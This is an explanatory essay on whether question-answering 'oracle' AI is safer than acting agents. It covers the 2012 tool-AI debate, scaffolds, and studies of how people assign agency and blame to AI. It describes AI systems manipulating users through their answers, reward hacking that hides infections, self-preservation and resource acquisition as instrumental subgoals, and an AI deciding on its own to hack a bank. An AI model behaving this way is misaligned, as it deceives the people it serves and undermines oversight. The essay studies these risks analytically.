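# Oracle and agent AI: does separating thinking from doing make AI safer?

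## What do "oracle" and "agent" mean, and where did the distinction come from?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, observing the results as it goes. Since at least 2012, researchers have argued over whether an oracle is much safer than an equally capable agent. They have also argued more broadly over whether a system that makes plans is safe if someone or something else carries them out.

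Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to find a way to cut its infection rate. An oracle would work through the records the staff gave it and report, in a page of text, that most of the infections follow catheter insertions on two wards and that removing catheters a day earlier would probably prevent a good share of them. It would then stop, and the infection-control nurse could follow the advice, ignore it or ask another question. An agent given the same request would have access to the hospital's systems. It might query the laboratory database, rewrite the cleaning rota, order different catheters, message the ward managers, wait two weeks, check the new infection counts and change the rota again. The reasoning in the two cases could be identical up to the point where the oracle gives its answer.

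### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which deals with AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom sorts these systems into four "castes", which *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) summarises for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator, for example, is an oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, so a genie told to deep-clean two wards would clean them and stop. A sovereign acts autonomously, possibly towards long-range objectives. A hospital that handed infection control to a sovereign would state the aim once and leave the system running. A tool is a system that its makers did not design to be goal-directed. A goal-directed system produces outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and does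 so across varied circumstances, so if one route to an outcome closes, it finds another.

The castes overlap. A genie with a sufficiently open-ended command is hard to tell from a sovereign, and either could be built to describe an action before performing it. In Grace's summary, Bostrom held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people would keep control of them and hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. He also thought the ranking by safety was less obvious than it looks, partly because a system that obeys one person is no safer than that person.

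Grace suggested placing the castes on two scales, goal-directedness and oversight, where oversight is how much continuing say people have in what the system does. The two usually trade off, since a machine that people direct closely has less need to direct itself. Grace imagined an exception, an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers and writes popular science books all day without supervision and without steering towards any particular outcome.

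Tool AI, in the sense most writers now use, is a system that computes and displays information or options and leaves the choice and the act to its user. Going only by what comes out of the machine, that is nearly an oracle. The difference people have in mind is usually one of motive. An AI safety explainer, *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?*, describes the usual picture of an oracle as a system with a bounded, short-term goal, namely answering. In Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, oracles come under genies, as systems that take on one limited task after another. (Computability theory has an unrelated use of the word, for an imaginary device that solves some problem in a single step.)

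Oracles and tools are both cases of thinker-doer separation, which is any arrangement in which one part, the planner, works out what to do and another part, the executor, does it. The executor can be a human or a machine. When nurses follow a printout from an oracle, the planner is a machine and the executors are people. When a company has one AI model write a list of steps and a second model click through them, it has also separated the thinker from the doer, but there may be no person between them.

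### The argument up to 2012

Bostrom had been discussing oracles for years before the book. In December 2005, on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, Michael Wilson described building an oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred" might be too strong, but that the goal of answering questions under simple constraints seemed easier to specify than the rival proposal. That proposal was an AI that would remake the world in accordance with "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. As an example of a simpler goal, he suggested finding the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and delivering it as a ten-page printout. People could ask such a system for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build more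 ambitious AI, before launching any AI that acts.

Wilson thought an oracle would be easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous. He wrote that anyone who asks it for a plan of action lets it optimise reality, using them as an intermediary. Bostrom's main reply was that an unwise person might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but the same person would presumably otherwise build a dangerous world-changing AI directly.

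The main academic treatment came seven years later in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions." The paper began from the premise that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed, and that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting the system to answering questions leaves a smaller problem, and the paper examined several parts of it: physical isolation (known as boxing), ways of measuring an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming a system so that it only answers, and the psychological weaknesses an oracle could exploit in the people reading its output. According to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, the paper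 concluded cautiously that oracles are probably safer than AI systems free to act.

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute. The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit that worked on "Friendly" AI, meaning agents with goals reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from switching on such an agent above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no trial run. One of his main complaints was that the institute had overlooked how almost all existing software works.

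Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver into accepting the first. He described the agent and the tool as two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation in a form the user can follow, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. Neither step of the tool is an instruction to maximise P, so Karnofsky called it "a category error" to say that the program "wants" something, and he saw no reason to expect deception in the summary. He rejected the label "oracle" because the oracles he had read about,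 including the one in the 2012 paper, were agents confined to a box, whereas a tool has no drive that would need confining.

He also addressed three replies to his argument. The first was that powerful AI would arise by rewriting its own code and would become an agent in the process. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. The second was that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend that people collect more. The third was that humans would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He conceded that this was possible but denied that it helped the institute's case, since people reckless enough to do that would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either.

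Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, wrote its answer on this point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that what he called a "planning Oracle" might be the right design, but denied that it was simple, that it was the obvious choice, or that building one would need a different kind of expert.

Karnofsky had elsewhere described the imagined program as a loop that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that no program can examine every possible action. Even a route planner uses search shortcuts, and the faster ones return a route that is only close to the best. On open-ended problems, the result depends on which answers the algorithm can easily generate as well as on the scoring rule, so nobody can predict the plan from the scoring rule alone. He added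 that the parts meant to understand the user's wishes and predict consequences were just names for things nobody knew how to build.

Yudkowsky then turned to the reporting step. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but its reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might propose a DNA sequence that yields a cancer-curing protein, and no human could verify that the protein would fold correctly. If the program is required to make its plans understandable, it must choose among possible explanations by predicting how each will change the user's beliefs, which makes the user's mind one of the things it optimises. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this can go wrong. A system asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease replies that death is certain and near. The patient gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. He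 wrote that telling a machine only to make suggestions was "just more English" and that the algorithm still had to be worked out.

He pointed out that software often acts without consulting anyone, though the programs people notice are the ones that consult them. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking permission, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

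In the comments, Karnofsky restated his proposal more precisely using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. People would compute AIXI's best policy, print it with a fixed routine that does not itself maximise anything, query the policy's effects, make adjustments until it looked safe, and carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only optimise its own sensory data, so nobody could state a goal for it about the outside world, and that its internal models have no labels a human could read. He also doubted that a superhuman planner could tell people what to do without reasoning about how its statements would affect them.

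Their disagreement depends on whether that doubt is justified. If a fixed printing routine can make a strong plan intelligible, Karnofsky's tool is possible and has no motive to mislead. If that takes a routine that models its reader, then something agent-like is involved at the step where people were meant to do their checking. Neither of them had a system to test this on, and they reasoned from route planners and chess programs. Karnofsky's claim also depended on programmers being able to separate the calculating step from what follows it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress on saying precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

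### What present-day systems consist of

The systems that people now argue about are mostly language models, which fit neither man's sketch. A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. During training, the program goes through an enormous body of text and at each position receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, a standard procedure adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. To write, the program draws a token from its own probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At this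 stage the model continues documents, so it may follow a question about catheters with a second question, as an exam paper would. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next in it.

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of feedback, a score for a whole answer or a whole series of actions. The score may come from a human rater, another model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this to turn a model that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, and to train models on long tasks where the score arrives only at the end. Pure prediction trains a model to match a given text, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including methods the developers never thought of.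 For example, a system rewarded for low infection counts in a simulated hospital could learn to recommend better hygiene, but it could also learn to recommend fewer tests, so that fewer infections are detected.

A language model by itself only emits text. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and connects its outputs to tools such as a search engine, a database, an email account or a command line. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of the available tools. The model writes a request, perhaps for last month's blood cultures from one ward. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the query, adds the result to the end of the text so far and calls the model again. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. The same model can therefore, without retraining, serve as something close to an oracle in a chat window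 and as an agent in a scaffold. The explainer *AI may pursue goals* describes making an agent by telling a planning tool to keep coming up with actions that make some goal more likely, and to execute them.

A language model chooses what to recommend and how to word it in one continuous computation, which contains no hand-written line of code that a programmer could change from "execute" to "display". Programmers can still decide what happens to the model's output. So the separation Karnofsky had in mind still exists in the scaffold, the software around the model, but is much harder to find within the model itself.

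A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The recommendation to run fewer tests would be a small instance. Larger worries come from instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. A system can't reduce infections or win at chess once it is switched off, so a capable planner with either goal has a reason to stay on, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to oracles if they have goals. The LessWrong entry describes an extreme case in which a system whose goal is to have correct beliefs might convert everything outside its box into computers, because more computing power could give it more correct beliefs. The argument applies only to systems that have a goal and can plan far enough ahead to act on it, and it doesn't show which systems those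 are.

### Three questions inside the word "agent"

People who disagree about whether an AI system is an agent are often answering different questions. One question is what the system's outputs connect to. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Byrnes, 2019) uses this test, defining an agent as an AI that might send emails or control machinery as well as answer questions. When a reader asked about a version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that could phone a hospital when told to, Byrnes replied that it would definitely be an agent. He has since written that the post no longer reflects his thinking. Under the post's definition, even a brilliant strategist isn't an agent if it can only reply in text, though a very simple program can be one. The test is at least easy to apply, because an inspector can trace where the outputs go.

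Whether a system is an oracle or an agent can also depend on what its training rewarded. Suppose two AI systems advise hospital staff through the same text interface. One was trained only to predict medical text, and the other was rewarded each time wards that followed its advice reported fewer infections. Training has pushed the second system towards whatever wording leads wards to report low numbers, so it acts on the hospital through its staff. A reader might not be able to tell the two systems apart from their answers, but could do so from the developer's training records.

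Another question is whether the system itself pursues goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat an oracle as an agent restricted to answering questions, and they expect most oracles to be motivated to manipulate users through the content of their answers. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay, which Grace quotes, that answering well already requires goals, because the system has to decide what to learn and choose one answer from all the possible ones. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal. Karnofsky found the passage vague and said it did not address the analogy with modern software. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, made the same distinction in his taxonomy, which, as LessWrong reports it, separates "true" oracles, which have goals, from advisers, question-answerers and predictors,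 which do not. Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the organisation LawZero, is meant to be a predictor with no goals of its own. Of the three questions, this is the hardest to answer for an actual system, because neither what the system is connected to nor its training records settle it. Researchers have to infer the answer from the system's behaviour across many circumstances, or from what they can understand of the network's internal workings.

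Older writing tends to assume that a system's training, its goals and what its outputs connect to come as a set. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) contrasted unsafe agents, which develop long-range goals, make plans of global scope and find effective means to implement them, with low-risk tools, which work on given problems with assigned resources and finish by delivering answers. Actual systems mix these features. A model trained only to predict text can run in a scaffold with access to a hospital's ordering system, while a model trained for months with reinforcement learning can be used in a chat window. Withdrawing access to the ordering system changes what the first model's outputs connect to, but not its training or any goals it may have.

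## Why does an AI that only answers seem safer than one that acts?

Part of an oracle's appeal is that people can turn down a bad idea before anything changes. A nurse can read an oracle's suggested rota and reject it, whereas an agent may have changed the rota before anyone notices. People say they want that kind of veto. In a survey of more than a thousand people, summarised in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask before acting when money, medical treatment or family logistics are at stake, even if asking slows them down. The summary gives no sampling details, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared algorithms with human decision-makers in financial and romantic matters. Participants in these experiments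 would give up some control for better results, and how they weighed the two depended on the context.

Someone can want a veto without having any view about what goes on inside the machine. But Karnofsky's case for tools relied on the claim that a tool doesn't want anything. People make such judgements about machines all the time, and psychologists have measured them.

### How people attribute minds to machines

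According to a theory that Heather Gray and colleagues made popular in 2007, people judge minds on two dimensions. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan and act, and experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel. Agency here is the observer's impression, so people may see plenty of it in a system that AI researchers would not call an agent. Gray's team asked people about 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. Respondents placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, and about level with a dead person for experience.

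*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. The 975 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated 13 of the 26 entities from 0 to 100, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The agency ratings measured how far participants thought an entity could make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control. The AI systems scored between 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) and 39 (Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy), compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. The AI systems scored even lower on experience, and participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

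In the study, ChatGPT and AgentGPT came closest to an oracle and an agent. Participants read that ChatGPT can converse, answer questions and provide information, and that AgentGPT can carry out tasks autonomously by breaking instructions into subtasks. They gave AgentGPT a somewhat higher agency score, seeing it as more of a planner. But much the same kind of model does the thinking in both, because AgentGPT is a scaffold that runs on OpenAI's language models, the family behind ChatGPT.

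The ability to move around mattered less than one might expect. Cicero and the chess and Go program AlphaZero only choose moves and messages in board games, but they scored well above Roomba, a self-steering vacuum cleaner. The order changed when Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored highest of the AI systems with 55, about level with a chimpanzee. The humanoid robot Sophia and two chatbots came next. The chatbots were Replika, which offers companionship, and Wysa, which offers mental-health support, and both scored above AgentGPT. People evidently assign moral responsibility to some machines that only talk, as well as to machines that carry out tasks, perhaps because these chatbots talk to people in distress.

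Such ratings probably come from a habit that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. People take this stance when they predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, instead of working from its physical make-up or its design. Nobody can follow all the calculations inside a chess computer, but any decent player can predict that it will capture an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win. Dennett held that the stance is justified wherever it predicts well, whatever the thing is made of.

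People watching an agent have many chances to take this stance. If the hospital's agent finds the laboratory database locked and messages the ward managers for the figures instead, anyone watching will say that it wants the figures. An oracle's readers rarely see it work around an obstacle, even if it tried and abandoned a thousand approaches while computing the answer. Yudkowsky's remark that telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal fits this explanation, because the reader sees only one output and people usually infer goals from many.

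### Does self-direction make an AI seem more threatening?

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested what people fear when they are told an AI runs itself. It defines autonomy as the capacity to self-govern and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Three pilot studies with 374 people established what the public understands by the two words. The researchers then ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults, having published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

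Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion acts completely independently and can turn itself on at any time. For example, it once switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion never acts independently and stays off until someone turns it on. All then answered questions about Corion's mind and about AI in general, including whether AI may harm people and future generations.

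Participants clearly noticed the difference between the descriptions, rating Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 in the autonomy group and 12 in the other. The effect on perceived harm was much smaller, about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.) At that size, a random person from the autonomy group would give a higher harm rating than a random person from the other group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The descriptions had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI development.

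The second experiment, with 256 people, varied sentience in the same way and raised perceived harm by a similar 0.32 standard deviations. The third and fourth, with 741 and 1,451 people, described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but sentience no longer did. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people told only that an AI is sentient may assume it is also autonomous, and feel threatened by that autonomy. They also note that the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, which may have changed what people had in mind. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in harm ratings and again did not affect support for bans.

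So autonomy makes AI seem slightly more threatening, and does so fairly reliably. The experiments varied whether Corion chose its own goals and decided when to start, but in every version it did the kind of work an oracle does, so they did not compare answering with acting. They therefore don't show how threatening people would find an AI that books flights on request but never sets its own goals, which would usually count as an agent.

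If people find AI alarming because they feel they are facing another mind, an oracle that seems more human might also seem riskier. Reani, He and Bao examined this in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), using a system that only gives advice. The 1,256 participants, mostly in the US, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, then rated how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The adviser had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a bot number, and either a warm conversational style or a procedural one.

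The conversational style made the adviser seem slightly more human, by 0.18 standard deviations. The photograph had a smaller effect and the name had none. No combination changed how much people trusted the adviser. Across all versions, people who found the adviser more human tended to think it more competent, and those who thought it more competent saw less risk in its advice. But overall, perceived risk rose slightly with perceived human-likeness, by less than a tenth of a point for each point, both on seven-point scales. Among people who knew a lot about finance, those who found the adviser more human saw more risk in following it, and the reassurance from perceived competence did not cancel this out. Among people who knew little about finance, only the reassurance was detectable.

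These links between impressions are correlations, since nobody can randomly assign participants to see a chatbot as humanlike. They are still evidence against the idea that people fear a machine in proportion to how human it seems. For an AI financial adviser, it mattered more whether it seemed competent, which is separate from whether it has motives of its own.

### Whom do people blame when a plan does harm?

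People tend to judge harm that someone causes by acting more harshly than equal harm that someone allows, which psychologists call omission bias. Advice is harder to classify, because the adviser does something but another person has to act before any harm follows. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that when a deliberate human action and a natural event both contribute to a harm, people tend to pick out the human action as the cause. A deliberate human action comes between the machine and the patient when a nurse follows an oracle's printout, but not when an agent changes the prescription itself.

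*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how people assign responsibility along such chains. Participants from the UK and the US read about a hack of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank that caused millions of dollars in losses. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how well it could foresee the outcome. In the first study, with 50 people, a user asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. Participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42, a difference of 0.78 standard deviations. The blame ratings were similar, at 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

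The next two studies varied who set the goal, who chose hacking as the means and who did the hacking. Each version had about 50 to 80 participants. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who set the goal | Who chose to hack | Who did the hacking | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | AI | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User | AI | AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
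| AI | AI | AI | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| AI | AI | User | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI | User | User | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When participants judged responsibility after the event, their ratings of the AI depended heavily on who had decided to break the law. They saw the user as the bigger cause when the AI carried out a hack the user had ordered, and the AI as the bigger cause when the hack was its own idea. Giving the AI its own goal as well made no significant difference, even though the AI in the story now sought money to increase its influence on society. Many AI safety researchers would find such an AI far more alarming than one that picks a bad method for a harmless errand.

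An AI that devised a crime and told a person to commit it was rated lower as a cause than an AI that devised and committed the crime itself (56 versus 78), and it was blamed less (57 versus 73). Their ratings for foreseeing the harm were close (65 and 69). Giving the work to a person seems to make the planner look less responsible but no less aware of what would happen. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups took part in different studies, the stories differed in other details, and Carro and Lagnado did not test that pair. They did compare an AI that orders a hack with an AI that carries out a user's order to hack, and found no significant difference in cause or blame.

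They attribute this to perceived autonomy. A person can refuse a criminal instruction, so someone who obeys seems to have chosen the crime, while an AI that obeys looks more like an instrument. In an earlier experiment with two humans, participants generally saw the one who carried out the act, not the one who gave the instruction, as its cause.

However, participants did not always rate an omission as less of a cause than an action. Another of the studies added the company that had built the AI. In one version, the company's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, and it released the AI anyway. In the other, it failed to test the AI properly. Participants rated the company at 78 and 82 as a cause, which was not a significant difference. The user's instructions also differed between these versions, so the comparison isn't clean, but participants clearly still saw the company as a cause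 when it had neglected testing.

The fifth study separated the AI's planner from its executor. About 80 participants per version read that the AI consisted of a language model, which interpreted the request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which had the necessary access and made the transfers. When the user had only asked for money, participants rated the tool at 78 as a cause and the language model at 69. This gap, about a third of a standard deviation, was statistically significant, as was a similar gap in blame. When the user had explicitly ordered the hack, participants rated the two parts about the same. So participants held the planner somewhat less responsible for not having touched the accounts itself, but still largely responsible.

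The split had a bigger effect on the user. In the version with the innocent request, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 when the AI was a single system to 25 when it had two parts, although the user had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the parties named in the story, even when the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. They also report that the split lowered the AI's rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's score alone. According to their appendix, they used the average of the two parts, which is 73.5, so the drop is about half as large as they report.

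This study measured how people judge responsibility after a disaster when the planner is separate from the executor. It didn't measure whether they would have thought the divided system less dangerous beforehand, or been more willing to let a company use it. To test that, researchers would describe the same plan and the same access to the bank to all participants, present the AI to some as one system and to others as two, and ask for a judgement before anything has gone wrong. The study's closest measure is its foreseeability ratings, where the difference between the language model (57) and the tool (64) was not statistically significant.

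### Two opposite accounts of the mistake

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Discord about how expert intuitions go wrong. Ngo thought it plausible that people could build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less agentic. By agency he meant, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. For example, he expected that a system trained to prove mathematical theorems could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world.

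Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimates had "a predictable bias". He argued that Ngo didn't know what mental machinery theorem-proving requires, and so imagined the abilities involved as more separate than they are. Humans prove theorems by reusing ways of thinking that evolved for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other humans. Anyone who understood how that works would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could spread to handaxes and to manipulating people. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Training it on red cars also teaches it to drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. If he is right, people overrate the safety of an oracle because they don't see how much of an agent's machinery good answers require.

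Ngo accepted the point but saw a bias in the other direction too. He said that people who don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities tend to "lump them together as one thing". Humans are clever and also seek power, so people expect any clever system to seek power. Ngo thought that human ambition had particular causes. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded people who gained power. Their genes could not pass on what parents had learned, so each child had to work out the world afresh. An AI trained to answer questions has no such history. Yudkowsky agreed that ignorance can have this effect. He said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and the brain areas that serve them would be more inclined to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

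A person can have both biases at once, about different pairs of abilities. For oracles, the question is whether answering hard questions and pursuing goals are the same ability, like driving red cars and driving blue ones, or separate abilities, like seeing and hearing. Yudkowsky thought this depended on the questions. He thought people could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that wasn't agentic. He expected science to be harder to separate from pursuing goals, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to tell them apart, and designing experiments is already a kind of planning.

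There is good evidence that the general public lumps autonomy and sentience together. When Pauketat and colleagues told people only that Corion was autonomous, ratings of its capacity to feel rose by about 30 points out of 100. When they told people only that it was sentient, ratings of its autonomy rose by about 37. Once the descriptions covered both traits explicitly, the spillover accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in answers. When a description leaves out one trait, people assume it goes with the other, as it usually does in humans, but they separate the two if told to. People also gave AgentGPT a higher agency score than ChatGPT, which might be a small case of the bias Yudkowsky described, since they saw a difference in the planner when the main difference was in the scaffold. However, none of this can show how AI systems work, and both men were talking about the intuitions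 of people who study AI.

Yudkowsky and Ngo both cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence. Yudkowsky recalled that the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each of many fields. GPT-3 had instead learned a wide range of skills with a simple design, which suggested to Yudkowsky that abilities are more closely connected than people think. Ngo replied that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly being agentic at all, which suggested that reasoning can exist without much agency. Yudkowsky thought this was because GPT-3 relied on huge numbers of memorised, shallow patterns, and he didn't expect the same to hold for systems that think more deeply.

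Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable disagreement over long tasks. Ngo imagined an AI that does excellent scientific work for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that, as he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

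A more direct test would be to train a series of increasingly capable models only to answer questions, then put them in a scaffold and give them long tasks. If their ability to pursue a goal improved in step with their answers, that would favour Yudkowsky's diagnosis. If they stayed poor at long tasks until someone trained them on such tasks, that would favour Ngo's. Researchers could also try to find and disable the parts of a network that it uses for planning. On Yudkowsky's view, this should also ruin the model's answers to the hardest questions, while on Ngo's it should leave most of them intact. Either result would show what a model is able to do, not what it is inclined to do. Yudkowsky accepted that a system with the skill to drive blue cars may never have driven one, though he thought building such a system was dangerous. Current models can both answer hard questions and complete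 long tasks, but their developers train them to do both, so we can't tell from them whether training on answers alone would have been enough to make them good at long tasks.

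## How easily does a question-answering system become an agent?

An oracle can become part of an agent without being changed. Someone can write a short program that sends the oracle a description of a situation, queries it for the next action that would best achieve a goal, carries out that action, and repeats the process with the new situation.

Suppose a hospital needs 400 more wound dressings by Friday and can spend £2,000. A programmer writes this goal into the loop and connects it to the stock list and an email account. In the first round, the program gives the oracle the current stock (60 dressings) and the time until the next delivery (nine days). The oracle recommends asking the hospital's usual supplier for an express delivery and drafts the email, which the program sends.

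In the second round, the program pastes in the supplier's reply, which offers only 150 dressings by Friday, for £600. The oracle answers that the hospital should accept and ask the hospital across town to lend the other 250. The program sends both messages. By the third round, the other hospital has agreed to the loan if the supplies manager signs a form, but an automatic reply shows that the manager is away until Monday. The oracle answers that the deputy on the duty list can sign instead. The program forwards the form, and the dressings arrive on Thursday.

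The oracle has only answered three questions, and a nurse could have got the same answers from a chatbot. But the oracle and the program together are an agent, because they pursue an outcome, observe the results and try another approach when one fails. Let *g* be the goal, *s*ₜ the description of the situation in round *t*, and *O* the oracle. The action is *a*ₜ = *O*(*g*, *s*ₜ), and carrying it out in that situation leads to a new one, described by *s*ₜ₊₁. The oracle only computes *a*ₜ, so something else has to carry it out and report *s*ₜ₊₁ to complete the loop.

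A nurse who follows an oracle's answer today and returns tomorrow with the results is completing a loop between the oracle and the world by hand. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world, meaning one that keeps the changes people make to it, is already an agent whose actions are text. They add that such an agent has less control over the world and can do less at a time. On their view, a programmer who automates this loop makes an existing agent faster and more effective.

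The definition is broad enough to cover both a system that gives a thousand people unrelated answers and one that works on a hospital's dressing shortage for three days. Only the second system's successive answers serve the same outcome, because the hospital's program repeats *g* in every question.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) gives a formal account that distinguishes oracles from agents differently. Wang uses "oracle" roughly as computability theory does, to mean a black box that another program can query. Each time a stationary oracle is asked the same question, it draws its answer from the same probability distribution. An agentic oracle's distribution also depends on a hidden state, which it keeps between questions, and on the state of an environment such as a set of files or a database. Each call produces a response and a new hidden state, and may change the environment.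 Wang counts an oracle as agentic if it directs its own steps towards a goal, has access to an environment, or both. If the hidden state never varies and no changing environment affects the answers, the definition reduces to that of a stationary oracle.

The caller sees only *q* and *r*. If the programmer hides the whole dressing loop behind a chat window, the manager types a request for 400 dressings and later reads that they will arrive on Thursday. The system may have produced that reply through a quick lookup or three days of emails. So a chat window is poor evidence that the system behind it is an oracle.

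### What the loop adds

An oracle produces nothing until someone asks it a question. The loop keeps sending it questions, so the system can keep working through Tuesday night without anyone thinking about dressings. Its initiative is limited, because a person still chose the goal and started the program.

The loop also lets the system recover from mistakes. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the oracle picks the right action 95 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the system will finish only about 36 per cent of its tasks. Now suppose four out of five mistakes are harmless, such as an email to a dead address, and the program reports them so the oracle can try again. The system will then finish about 81 per cent of its tasks, even though the oracle is no more accurate.

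The remaining failures come from what Wang calls goal loss, when an action makes a previously achievable goal impossible to reach. A bad answer from a stationary oracle usually means asking one more question, but a program that acts on a bad answer might delete the only copy of the stock records. Wang shows that if every route to a goal carries some risk of goal loss, that risk can limit how well the system does, however many questions it asks.

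*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of memory: the state of a paused task, a record of past events, learned procedures, and permission to act after the original job is over. The oracle in the dressing example needs no memory of its own, because the program can paste the earlier emails into each question. But the email account stays connected after Friday unless someone disconnects it. The same survey finds much better evidence that agents can complete a bounded task than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

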